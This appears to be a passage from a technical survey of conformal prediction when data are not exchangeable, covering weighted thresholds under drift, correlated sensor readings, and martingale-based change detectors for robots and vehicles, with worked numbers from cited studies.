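Barber and colleagues work out a case in which a regression model removes the problem. The inputs form an autocorrelated series, but the noise in the outcome is independent from one step to the next. Swapping two raw examples then remains detectable however much data there is. The effect of the swap on the model's errors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, because the fitted model accounts for the inputs and leaves mostly independent noise. (Correlation in the errors themselves is a separate difficulty.)

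Coverage loss can also be small when the sequence as a whole is far from exchangeable. In another of their examples, a yes-or-no outcome has probability 0.5 + ε at even steps and 0.5 − ε at odd steps. The bound limits the coverage gap to 4ε, or 4 percentage points when ε = 0.01. Yet anyone who compared odd and even steps in a long enough record could be almost certain that the sequence isn't exchangeable.

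### Weights that fade with age

Since the bound is a weighted average, a team can lower it by giving little weight to the examples that probably differ most from the new one, which under drift are the oldest. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that decay geometrically, w_i = ρ^{n+1−i} with ρ between 0 and 1. The latest calibration example has weight ρ and the one before it has weight ρ².

Suppose the examples are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per step in total variation distance, so that an example k steps old is at most εk away from the new one. By the lemma its swap distance is at most 2εk, and

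coverage gap ≤ Σ 2εk·ρ^k / (1 + Σ ρ^k) ≤ 2ε/(1 − ρ), with both sums over k = 1, …, n.

The middle expression is 2ε times the average age of the data, counting the new example as age zero. For a long record, that average is ρ/(1 − ρ), or 99 steps when ρ = 0.99. The bound is then 200ε, regardless of the record's length. Without weights, the average age is about n/2, and the same argument gives a bound of εn, which grows as the system collects more data. For ε = 0.0001 and 2,000 examples, the bounds are 2 percentage points with weights and 20 without.

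A step here is one calibration example, so the frequency of new labels matters as much as the speed of drift. In the earlier example, the sensor's spread grows by 1% a week, which for normal errors is a total variation distance of about 0.005 a week. With ρ = 0.99 and one labelled reading a week, the bound on lost coverage is about 96 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. The bound falls to 14 points with one reading a day and 0.6 points with one an hour.

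After an abrupt change, the old examples may have nothing in common with the new one, so their swap distances may be as large as 1. If the change happened k steps ago and the data have been steady since, the gap is at most the older examples' remaining share of the total weight, which is at most ρ^k. For ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 points after 100 steps, 13 after 200 and 5 after 300. These are worst cases. For the range sensor whose spread suddenly doubles, the actual gap falls from 31 points to about 5 after 100 new labelled readings.

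Discounting old data helps only if new labelled readings keep arriving. If a technician calibrates a sensor in one afternoon and nobody measures a true distance again, all the calibration examples are about equally old, and no weighting of them will track the drift.

### The price in effective sample size

Fading weights leave fewer examples to set the threshold. For their election experiment, described below, Barber and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry the same information:

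(Σ w_i + 1)² / (Σ w_i² + 1)

For geometric weights and a long record, the effective sample size is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 199 when ρ = 0.99. A sensor with a million stored readings then has a threshold about as variable as one based on 199 readings. If the readings are i.i.d., the standard deviation of coverage across such thresholds is about 2 percentage points.

The drift bound 2ε/(1 − ρ) equals ε times one more than the effective sample size, so halving the bound by lowering ρ also roughly halves the effective sample size. The table gives the figures for three values of ρ, assuming a long record.

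| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound under drift of ε per step | Steps after a changepoint until ρ^k is below 5 points | Target coverage must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 40ε | 59 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 200ε | 299 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 2,000ε | 2,995 | 99.9% |

The last column follows from the new example's share of the total weight, which is at least 1 − ρ, because the new example's score is treated as infinite. If α is no larger than that share, the threshold is infinite and the region contains every possible outcome. A team that wants 99.9% coverage must therefore choose ρ above 0.999, which means drawing on thousands of labelled readings.

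*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing the weights only to minimise the bound puts all the weight on the new example and discards all the calibration data. The paper therefore adds a reward for spreading the weights evenly, measured by entropy. The best weights then fall off exponentially with the swap distance, and if that distance grows in proportion to age, they are exactly ρ^{n+1−i}. This explains the geometric form but doesn't determine ρ, which depends on the rate of drift and on how much the team values a large effective sample. Barber and colleagues leave the optimal choice open.

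### Simulations with known drift

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on simulated sequences of 2,000 examples with four inputs and a target coverage of 90%. The outcome was a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. In one setting the coefficients stayed fixed, in another they jumped after steps 500 and 1,500, and in a third they moved steadily from their first values to their last. Both changes were pure concept shifts. From step 100 onwards, each method predicted the next outcome and then added the actual outcome to its data.

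The first method was ordinary conformal prediction with a least-squares model. The second used the same model but weighted the errors with ρ = 0.99. The third also fitted the model by weighted least squares, so old data counted for less in both the predictions and the threshold. The table gives average coverage over 200 runs, with the average interval width in brackets.

| Simulated data | No weights | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
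|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging | 0.900 (3.31) | 0.907 (3.39) | 0.907 (3.42) |
| Changepoints | 0.835 (5.99) | 0.884 (6.83) | 0.906 (4.13) |
| Steady drift | 0.838 (3.73) | 0.888 (4.29) | 0.907 (3.45) |

On unchanging data, the weights did almost no harm. Under both kinds of change, the unweighted method lost more than 6 points of coverage on average. The loss varied over time. Coverage dropped steeply just after each changepoint, and under steady drift it declined slowly and was lowest at the end. The unweighted method updated its data at every step, so a system with a fixed threshold and model would probably have done worse.

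Weighting the threshold alone recovered most of the coverage by widening the intervals to make up for the outdated model. Weighting both the threshold and the model recovered all of it with narrower intervals, because an updated model needs less margin. Under steady drift, the width of these intervals came close to 3.29, the width of a 90% interval given perfect knowledge of the coefficients. After each changepoint, weighting both overcovered for a while because the model had adapted but the threshold still gave some weight to the earlier large errors.

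These runs used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate outcome instead of setting calibration data aside. Its usual guarantee doesn't cover models that treat old and new examples differently. To restore a guarantee, Barber and colleagues swap the time labels of the new example and one randomly chosen older example before fitting. Split conformal prediction doesn't need this swap because its model stays fixed. When they repeated the simulations with split conformal prediction, the results were very similar, with coverage of 0.836 and 0.839 without weights and between 0.893 and 0.914 with them.

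Farinhas and colleagues extend this approach and its bound from missed coverage to any loss that has fixed limits and never increases as the region grows. One example is the fraction of true labels that the region leaves out, which for a camera could be the fraction of objects it fails to report. They adapted the simulation to a task with ten possible labels, allowed an average loss of 0.20, and kept ρ = 0.99. Weighting reduced the loss from 0.246 to 0.196 with changepoints and from 0.225 to 0.182 under drift.

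### The electricity record and its shuffled copy

In a simulation, the designer chooses the form of the drift. Barber and colleagues also used real data, Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, to predict the power transferred between New South Wales and Victoria from prices and demand in the two states. They kept only the hours from 9 am to noon to limit daily cycles, which left 3,444 time points. They then ran the same methods on a randomly shuffled copy of the data.

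| Electricity data | No weights | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.852 (0.565) | 0.890 (0.606) | 0.893 (0.527) |
| Shuffled | 0.899 (0.639) | 0.908 (0.652) | 0.908 (0.663) |

The shuffled copy contains the same examples in a different order, so it has the same outliers and the same imperfect fit to a linear model. Unweighted coverage was 0.899 on the shuffled copy and 0.852 on the original, so the 4.7-point loss comes from the order of the data rather than from a poor model or an awkward error distribution. Shuffling removes both drift and the correlation between neighbouring readings, so this control can't separate their contributions to the loss.

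The timing of the loss suggests drift. Coverage fell well below 90% for a long stretch in the middle of the record, when the transfers were noisier, and recovered when the noise fell. The range sensor behaves the same way, losing coverage when its errors grow but not when they shrink.

The order of the data also helps narrow the intervals. The method that weighted both threshold and model produced intervals with an average width of 0.527 on the data in its original order and 0.663 on the shuffled data. Giving recent examples more weight helps the model only when they resemble the next example more than older ones do, and shuffling removes that difference. Testing on randomly shuffled recordings hides the effect of drift on coverage and may also hide the benefit of a model that discounts old data.

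A move to a new place is harder to correct for than a gradual change over time. In a third experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted changes in the Democratic vote between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957. The weights favored counties with similar populations in 2016 and gave an effective sample size of 100. Coverage rose from 0.743 without weights to 0.820 with a weighted threshold, and to 0.840 when the model was weighted too, which was still 6 points short of the target. A robot calibrated in one building and sent to another faces a similar problem, because even its most relevant old examples may not be very close to the new ones.

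### What the bound cannot certify

In practice, nobody can calculate the bound from the data. The swap distance compares the distributions of entire sequences, but a deployed system observes each sequence only once. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is typically unknown. They mention that other divergence measures, which are easier to estimate, can give an upper limit on it in some cases, but they offer these as heuristics.

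Barber and colleagues reply that choosing sensible weights takes only qualitative knowledge. Someone who expects gradual drift can use geometric weights without knowing the rate. The experiments support this, since one value of ρ set in advance worked for jumps, steady drift and the electricity record. But the bound can't serve as a safety certificate without a number for ε, and a short trial is a poor source for that number, as the year-long gas-sensor record showed. Barber and colleagues call it an important open question whether a system can detect from its own data that the gap has become large. The weights must also be fixed in advance, and weights estimated from the data need a separate analysis.

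Another weakness is that the bound is additive. It limits how many percentage points coverage can lose, which is of little use when the permitted error rate is tiny. If the range sensor has a 99.9% target and its spread doubles, coverage falls to 90%. This loss of 10 points is smaller than the 31 points lost at a 90% target, but errors become a hundred times as frequent, compared with about four times at the 90% target. Even a bound of 2 points would permit 21 times the intended number of errors at the 99.9% target.

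Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative bound for independent data. Suppose each calibration example comes from the same distribution as the new one with probability 1 − δ, and from any other distribution with probability δ. The error rate is then at most α/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.02 and a 99.9% coverage target (α = 0.1%), this bound is 0.102%, whereas the additive bound is about 4%.

This version suits a calibration set with a few faulty entries, such as distances that a technician wrote down wrongly. It does not help with the ageing sensor, because it requires a proportion of the calibration errors to come from the new distribution. After the spread doubles, errors above 10 cm are about a thousand times as common as they were during calibration, and the ratio grows without limit for larger errors. The only possible value of δ is therefore 1, which makes the bound infinite.

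## Correlated measurements from an unchanging source

Readings that resemble their neighbours are not exchangeable even without drift, as in the earlier example of the slowly wandering range error. A camera that records ten frames a second captures almost the same wall in each. A tracking filter starts every estimate from the previous one, so it carries its errors forward. One wrong estimate of a robot's position displaces every map cell the robot recorded from there. A thousand readings from one drive therefore hold much less information than a thousand from separate drives.

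### What a correlated record is worth

Suppose the range sensor's errors are normal with a constant mean of zero and a constant spread, and that errors h steps apart have a correlation of 0.95^h. For a long record of n readings, the usual approximation to the effective sample size is

n × (1 − 0.95)/(1 + 0.95).

With n = 1,000, the formula gives about 26. It describes how precisely the average error can be estimated from the record. A threshold depends on how often errors exceed a given size, and those events are less correlated than the errors themselves, so a similar calculation for a 90% threshold on absolute errors gives about 70.

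Coverage varies much more between calibration runs when the readings are correlated. Its standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points when the record holds as much information as 70 independent readings, and would be about 6 if it held only as much as 26, compared with just under 1 for 1,000 independent readings. A technician who calibrates on one correlated record could easily get 86% coverage with no sign of it in the data.

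Misses also cluster. In this example, another miss follows a miss about three times in four, compared with one time in ten if errors were independent. A planner that relies on the next reading to correct a miss will usually get another miss.

Discounting old data makes the shortage worse. For geometric weights with ρ = 0.99, the approximation for the average error gives an effective sample size of about 6 on these correlated readings, instead of 199. A team that faces both drift and correlation therefore needs a longer memory than it would with drift alone.

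### Dependence that fades

Average coverage is affected much less than these figures might suggest, provided that the dependence between readings fades as the gap between them grows, a property called *mixing*. One measure of mixing is the β-mixing coefficient β(τ), the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the readings before and after a gap of τ steps and the distribution they would have if the two stretches were independent. For the range sensor, β(τ) is roughly 0.95^{τ+1}/π when the gap is long, which is just under 0.01 at 67 steps.

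Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, proved that ordinary split conformal prediction keeps approximate coverage on stationary mixing data. Their guarantee has the form

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (ε_cal + δ_cal + ε_train).

With probability at least 1 − δ_cal, the fraction of calibration scores below a given threshold is within ε_cal of the true probability of a score falling below it. The term ε_train measures the dependence that remains between the training data and the new reading. The proof bounds ε_cal by splitting the calibration record into blocks and treating well-separated blocks as nearly independent. The blocks appear only in the proof, so the engineer runs the same procedure as before. If the distribution also drifts, the penalty includes the total variation distance between the new example's distribution and that of a randomly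 chosen calibration example.

The penalty is loose. For independent data, where the true loss is zero, ε_cal is √(ln(2/δ_cal)/(2n)). With 1,000 readings and δ_cal = 0.01, the total penalty is about 6 percentage points.

A later paper explains more closely why the method so often works on time series. The swapping bound of Barber and colleagues is little help here, because moving one reading to a distant position puts it between neighbours that it doesn't match. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, exchange whole stretches instead. They cut the record in two, delete τ readings between the pieces, and put the later piece first. Nearly all neighbours stay together, so if dependence fades within τ steps, the rearranged record has almost the same distribution as one in the original order. They call the total variation distance between the two a *switch coefficient*.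 For a stationary sequence it is at most 2β(τ), and for a model trained on separate data that uses only the current input, the result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)].

The first term accounts for the deletion, since removing τ scores can move the threshold by at most τ ranks. For the range sensor with 1,000 readings, the bound on lost coverage is smallest at a gap of about 67, where it is about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 readings it is 1.3 points. Barber and Pananjady summarise the earlier bound of Oliveira and colleagues as √(τ/n) + 2β(τ), which is about 27 points for 1,000 readings before its logarithmic factors are included. They also construct stationary sequences whose coverage loss is at least (1 − α)/4 times the new bound, so no general bound in terms of mixing could be much smaller.

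In their simulation, each error was the sum of t + 1 consecutive random draws, and the model used the true relation between input and outcome. Over a million trials per setting, the loss of coverage grew roughly in proportion to t/n, which fits the linear form.

This guarantee is still an average over calibration runs, so it allows the wide variation between runs described above. Oliveira and colleagues also bound the fraction of readings covered within a single long run. In a simulation with 15,000 calibration and 15,000 test readings, that fraction stayed near 90%.

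In their best-known test, they simulated a series in which each value was λ times the previous one plus fresh noise, calibrated on 500 values, and found coverage above 89% for λ up to 0.99. But the models received the previous 11 values as inputs, so a good model can predict the correlated part of the series, leaving errors that are nearly independent. A range sensor's errors stay correlated unless someone measures the true distances and feeds the past errors back to the model.

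On real data, the losses in coverage were modest and shrank with longer calibration records. For minute-by-minute prices of Brent crude oil in 2021, coverage during volatile periods was 87.1% with 500 calibration points and 89.3% with 5,000. Oliveira and colleagues also used a single threshold for temperature forecasts at 7,512 places around the globe. Coverage averaged 90.9%, but the standard deviation between places was 13 percentage points. If a robot uses a single threshold for all the cells of its map, the average coverage could hide similar differences between cells.

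### Whole runs, wider spacing and learned weights

The cleanest remedy is to treat each run as one example, so that only the runs need to be exchangeable. In *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) take the largest score in each calibration run and set the threshold from these maxima. The resulting regions contain the true state at every step of a new run with probability 1 − α.

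This method needs at least (1 − α)/α runs to give a finite threshold, which is 19 runs for 95% coverage. (Splitting the error rate across 100 steps would require 1,999.) A single drive with a thousand readings counts as only one example, so its threshold is infinite at any useful coverage target. The regions are also wide because the worst moment of each run sets their size.

With only one long record, a team can calibrate on widely spaced readings. Keeping every 60th reading from the range sensor leaves 17 of the 1,000 and reduces the correlation between consecutive kept readings to about 0.05. For a 90% target, the threshold is then the largest of the 17 errors, and for 95% it is infinite. Spacing discards data and adds no information, but it makes the sample size in the formula roughly match the number of independent readings.

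Blocked calibration keeps all the readings but rearranges them in blocks, so most neighbouring readings stay together. Oliveira and colleagues note that one such method, by Chernozhukov and colleagues, works under a weaker mixing condition than their own. The user has to choose the block structure, which affects both the guarantee and the amount of computation. When training and calibration data come from one record, it is sensible to leave a gap between them, because the first calibration scores may depend on the readings used to train the model, as Barber and Pananjady show.

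Correlation can also make the regions narrower. If the range sensor's last error is known, the next one will probably be close to it. If the correlation is known exactly, a 90% interval for the next reading needs a margin of 1.2 cm, compared with 4 cm without that knowledge.

Lee, Xu and Xie (2024), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, use a four-step method to learn this kind of pattern from past errors.

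1. Take the last w errors as the current pattern.
2. Compare it with every earlier stretch of w errors.
3. Give the error that followed each stretch a weight that is larger when the stretch resembles the current pattern.
4. Set the interval from the weighted errors, choosing the lower and upper ends that make it narrowest.

Unlike the geometric weights of the previous section, which depend only on age, these weights depend on how closely past circumstances resemble the present ones, so an old error can still count heavily. Lee and colleagues report that their intervals are narrower than those of competing methods, with no loss of coverage. Their guarantee of coverage in each situation holds only in the limit of a long record and assumes that the errors are stationary and mixing. The method also needs the true outcome after every prediction. Electricity forecasts meet this requirement, but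 Weisman and colleagues point out that in tracking the true state usually stays unknown.

### Filters, maps and failure detectors

A Kalman filter tracks a moving object by combining a motion model's prediction with each new measurement. It also computes a region of likely states, but that region is reliable only if the real motion and noise match the filter's model. Weisman and colleagues tested several ways of calibrating such regions on simulated systems. The simplest keeps the shape of the filter's region and uses calibration data to set its size. The table shows results for a target of 5% missed states, calibrated separately at each time step. Size means width in the first three rows and volume in the last.

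| Simulated system | Missed by the filter's own region | Missed after calibration | Size relative to the filter's own region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 5.0% | 4.9% | 1.01 |
| Nonlinear | 15.8% | 5.0% | 1.35 |
| Nonlinear, wrong motion model | 90.8% | 4.9% | 3.13 |
| Chaotic (Lorenz attractor) | 41.5% | 4.2% | 7.27 |

Calibration corrected even a badly wrong motion model, because the model was equally wrong in the calibration and test runs. Weisman and colleagues concede that changed operating conditions may break exchangeability between runs. Their thresholds also cover only as many steps as the calibration runs, so a filter calibrated on 100-step runs has no guarantee after step 100.

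Work on mapping makes a weaker case for exchangeability. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* proposes dividing each point's error by its estimated uncertainty to make scores from near and far points more alike. This can help with unequal spread, but it doesn't remove the dependence between points in the same frame. The paper bases its argument for exchangeability on calibration and test data coming from the same sensor, software and kind of environment. These shared conditions make the distributions similar, but they don't make the readings exchangeable.

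Its experiment on rendered indoor scenes used calibration data from three random trajectories of hundreds of frames each, with a 99% target for individual points. The scores in this experiment were plain distances, without the scaling. The estimated regions enclosed the true path and map, but three trajectories give little evidence about variation between trajectories. A 99% guarantee for whole trajectories would need at least 99 calibration trajectories.

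Failure detection fits the whole-run approach better. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a network on successful runs of two-armed robots that handle cables in a data centre. The network predicts the next camera images and joint positions, and the detector uses the network's uncertainty as a failure score. It smooths this score over 50 steps, keeps the maximum for each run, and raises an alarm if the maximum exceeds a threshold set from held-out successful runs. If the runs are exchangeable, at most a fraction α of normal runs cause an alarm.

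Ward and colleagues acknowledge that time steps are correlated and that this design assumes exchangeability between runs instead of between steps. They also warn that wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can invalidate the threshold during a long deployment. Their evaluation repeatedly split the held-out successful runs at random, so it could not measure the effect of such changes over time.

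### A fleet in the same storm

Separate runs can also depend on one another. Cars in one city share weather, a power supply and often software, so they can fail together, as when a blackout stalled a robotaxi fleet. Ward and colleagues mention that damage from failures can compound across fleets, but their guarantee covers only one run at a time.

Suppose a storm comes one day in twenty, and a fixed prediction region covers 92% of readings on dry days and 52% on stormy ones. Average coverage is 90%, the level promised for each car. If 100 cars each take a reading at the same moment, about 8 regions miss on a dry day and about 48 in a storm. If misses were independent and occurred at the average rate of 10%, 48 out of 100 would practically never happen. An operator who hires enough remote staff to help ten cars at once will be short of staff in a storm.

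The shared weather also limits how much information the fleet can collect in a day. In this example, the misses of any two cars have a correlation r of about 0.08. The effective sample size of m cars is m/(1 + (m − 1)r), which is about 11 for 100 cars and never exceeds 12, however large the fleet. Adding cars therefore cannot substitute for collecting data in more kinds of weather.

Cars in the same storm may still be exchangeable with one another. If some of them obtain true distances during the storm, their errors can set a valid threshold for the rest. Data from a single dry day cannot set a valid threshold for the storm, even if the whole fleet gathered it. A team can instead treat each day as one example, with one score for the whole fleet. A 90% target then requires at least nine days, and nine days chosen at random have a 63% chance of including no storm.

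## Detecting a change with a bounded false-alarm rate

A team that calibrated its fleet on nine dry days has no data about storms, but it can still detect the first one because many readings will have unusually high scores. High scores also occur occasionally in dry weather, so the team needs a rule for how many justify an alarm and a limit on how often that rule raises a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

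The simplest rule is to run an ordinary statistical test after every reading and raise an alarm the first time it rejects. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but each repetition adds another chance. With tests on 20 separate batches of readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

False alarms still build up, though more slowly, when each test reuses all the earlier readings, because the tests then depend on one another. Hao and Chan (2026), in *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings*, simulated this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the readings and a reference distribution. They ran the test after every reading at a nominal 5% level, on data that followed the reference. It had wrongly rejected in 60% to 63% of runs by reading 2,500 and in 64% to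 66% by reading 5,000.

A stricter test at each step can keep the total error rate within 5%. One schedule allows an error rate of 0.05 × 6/(πt)² at reading t, and these rates add up to 5% over an endless stream. With this schedule, false rejections fell to about 1.5%. But at reading 1,000 the test rejects only if the p-value is below 3 in 100 million, and Hao and Chan found that it had little power to detect real differences.

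### Betting against exchangeability

A test martingale accumulates evidence from one reading to the next. It is the running wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and bets against exchangeability at odds that offer no expected gain if the data are exchangeable. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) build one from conformal p-values in four steps.

1. Give the new reading a score and compute its conformal p-value p_n by ranking it among all n scores so far. Break ties at random.
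2. Before seeing p_n, choose a bet ε between −1 and 1. A negative ε wins on small p-values, a positive one wins on large p-values, and ε = 0 means no bet.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(p_n − 0.5).
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform. Their mean is 0.5, so the factor in step 3 averages 1 for every ε. Because the p-values are independent, past ones don't help in choosing a profitable bet.

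By *Ville's inequality*, if there is no change, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching c, which happens with probability q. The expected wealth is then at least q × c, and stopping cannot raise it above 1, so q is at most 1/c. If the monitor raises an alarm at c = 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

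Suppose someone knocks the range sensor's mount by 5 cm while a technician is still measuring true distances. The score is the signed error, so a large positive error gets a small p-value. With the original spread of 2.43 cm, an error of 5 cm is larger than about 98% of earlier errors, so its p-value is about 0.02. With ε = −1, each such reading multiplies the wealth by 1.48. The wealth reaches 75 after eleven readings and 110 after twelve, so the alarm comes at the twelfth. Real errors would scatter around 5 cm and some bets would gain less, so an alarm at the thirteenth or fourteenth reading is more likely.

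The bettor seldom knows which way the scores will move. Vovk and colleagues therefore divide the starting wealth equally among three bettors with ε = −1, 0 and 1. Before each reading, every bettor puts 1% of its wealth into a pool, which the three then share equally. The total wealth follows that of whichever bettor is winning, and it remains a test martingale.

### Delay and restarts

When nothing has changed, the wealth usually shrinks. With ε = −1 and uniform p-values, a typical reading reduces it by about 4.4%. The expected wealth stays at 1 only because of extremely rare lucky runs. The three-way bettor loses more slowly, but in simulations by Vovk and colleagues its median wealth after a million normal readings was still 10^−1720. If a change comes late, the bettor has to win back these losses before an alarm is possible.

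The CUSUM (cumulative sum) scheme avoids this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The related Shiryaev–Roberts scheme starts a new bettor with one unit of wealth at every reading and adds up all the bettors' wealth. Neither scheme keeps the lifetime guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is at least c readings, but one will eventually occur. With c set to a million, the simulated Shiryaev–Roberts scheme took 1.1 million readings on average to raise a false alarm, and half the runs had one within 0.8 million. At ten readings a second, the mean is 31 hours and the median is 22 hours.

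*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the lifetime guarantee. Its method also starts a new bettor at every reading, but all the bettors share a single unit of starting wealth. The bettor that starts at reading s gets a share of roughly 1/(s ln² s), which is held as cash until that reading. Ville's inequality applies to the total wealth because it starts at 1 and its expected value does not grow.

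The table shows how many readings after a change each scheme needs to detect it, assuming typical losses before the change, a p-value of 0.02 for every later reading, and ε = −1 for every bettor.

| Normal readings before the change | One bettor, alarm at 100 | Shared starting wealth, alarm at 100 | CUSUM, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | at most 15 | 24 |
| 100 | 24 | at most 33 | at most 24 |
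| 1,000 | 128 | at most 41 | at most 24 |
| 10,000 | 1,166 | at most 48 | at most 24 |

The first two schemes have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas CUSUM may raise one every 10,000 readings on average. Liu and colleagues prove that if a detector limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if it knows the distributions before and after the change.

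Detection delay also depends on the score. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, calibrated them on 1,000 more white wines, and then switched the stream to red wines. With a random forest, the median delay before an alarm at wealth 100 was 70 red wines when the score was the signed error and 222 when it was the absolute error. With a support vector model, the delays were 156 and 720. The switch probably moved most errors in one direction, which absolute values partly hide. A prediction region can keep using absolute errors while the monitor uses signed ones.

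The quickest score, which raised the alarm after a median of 29 wines, was the distance from each wine's chemical profile to the nearest one in the training data. It does not require the ratings, which makes it useful for robots, since they seldom learn the true outcome. But such a score also responds to changes in the inputs that do not make the predictions worse.

### Detectors for vehicles and robots

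On the road nobody measures true distances, so most detectors for vehicles score the camera images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested two of these detectors on a simulated emergency braking system. A car drove at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stopped car about 100 m ahead, while one network estimated the distance from camera images and another controlled the brake. The distance network was trained on images with light rain. When the simulated rain grew heavier, which changed only the images, the distance error in one run reached almost 11 m and the car hit the stopped car.

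Both detectors use *inductive conformal anomaly detection*, which computes a p-value by ranking each new score against a fixed calibration set, here 2,040 images. They then bet on small p-values. The detectors use different scores, each computed by a trained network.

- *Reconstruction error.* A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and generates similar ones from the compressed form, produces several versions of each frame. The score of a version is its squared difference from the frame.
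- *Distance from a centre.* Another network maps normal images close to a single point, and the score is the squared distance from it. This detector combines the p-values of the last 5 to 20 frames in a sliding window.

In 92 of 200 runs the rain became heavier than in training, and both detectors raised an alarm in all 92. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames depending on the settings, or at most about a second. A car at 95 km/h covers 26 m in a second. The other 108 runs produced zero to two false alarms.

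These counts do not guarantee a false-alarm rate, because Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by a search that aimed for an average delay below 25 frames. Even zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run. Ville's inequality does not apply here because several versions of one frame resemble each other, so their p-values tend to be all small or all large. In one normal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, and the detector's output rose until the car had passed the sign.

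The same detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs in which black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. Only 69 of those runs ended in a crash, so a detected change does not always cause harm.

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos followed up with *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021), which gave more weight to the pixels that most influence the distance estimate. With or without the weights, the detector caught every run with heavy rain and every run with a lead car of twice the normal size. In 50 runs at distances between 15 and 45 m, which the training data had left out, the detector missed 11 to 14 without weights and only 2 or 3 with them. But the weights also caused 3 or 4 false alarms in 50 normal runs, compared with none for the unweighted detector. Kaur and colleagues designed another conformal detector,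 CODiT (2023), specifically for time series from cyber-physical systems.

For robots that repeat a task, a slower method gives a firmer guarantee. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to tell which of two images is more recent. After each new episode, such as one taxi run by an aircraft, the classifier compares an image from that episode with an old image held back from training. If the data are exchangeable, it is right half the time, however it was trained. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 2e/(1 + e), or 1.46, and a wrong one by 2/(1 + e), or 0.54, which average to 1. The new image then joins the training data, so the classifier can learn about a change while it is under way.

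The main experiment used a flight simulator in which an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a runway. The classifier learned from morning and afternoon images, and evening images then arrived in order as the light faded. Luo and colleagues compared the classifier with two conformal martingales that score an image by its distance from the nearest training image, one using raw images and the other using features from a pre-trained network. All three methods raised an alarm when their wealth reached 100.

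| Detector | Average episodes until the alarm | Missed changes in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency classifier | 14.45 | 0 | 2 |
| Conformal martingale, raw images | 161.18 | 34 | 2 |
| Conformal martingale, learned features | 37.44 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier needs at least 13 correct answers in a row to reach 100, so an average of 14.45 is close to the best this bet allows. In a hardware demonstration, a floating robot had to dock at a printed target, and the researchers covered a little more of the target after each episode. The classifier raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither of the other detectors had raised an alarm by then.

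The method's delay is measured in episodes, so it cannot stop an aircraft that meets sudden fog on its current run. Luo and colleagues suggest that a large fleet could supply many episodes at once. But 13 robots in the same storm can supply 13 correct answers within minutes, even though storms are a normal part of the climate.

### When new readings join the reference set

Ranking each reading among all earlier ones makes a change harder to detect over time, because readings from after the change gradually fill the reference set. Suppose the set holds 1,000 old scores and every score after the change is higher than all of them. The first new p-values are close to zero. After 1,000 new readings, half the set is new and the average p-value is 0.25. After 9,000, it is 0.45, and a bet on small p-values gains very little. In one run of the wine experiment based on absolute errors, the wealth stopped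 growing after about 900 red wines. The problem is worst for slow drift, because each reading differs little from those just added to the set.

The response is to rank every new score against a fixed reference set. Shaer and colleagues developed this version in 2026, and Liu and colleagues build on it. But the sampling error in a fixed set never averages out. If the reference errors happen to be slightly too small, all new p-values will be slightly too small as well, and a bettor's wealth can grow even if the sensor has not changed. The detectors for emergency braking also use a fixed calibration set and do not account for this.

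Shaer and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the bet. The wealth factor becomes

1 + κ[ε(p − 0.5) − |ε|b],

where κ is a constant that keeps the factor between 0 and 2, and b is a limit on the sampling error. For n reference scores, b can be √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the chance that the true error exceeds the limit. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1/c + δ.

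The penalty prevents the test from detecting small changes. A constant bet can grow only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than b, which at δ = 5% is 0.136 for 100 reference scores and 0.043 for 1,000. For the range sensor with signed errors, a constant bet therefore cannot detect a bias below about 1.2 cm with 100 reference errors, or 0.4 cm with 1,000.

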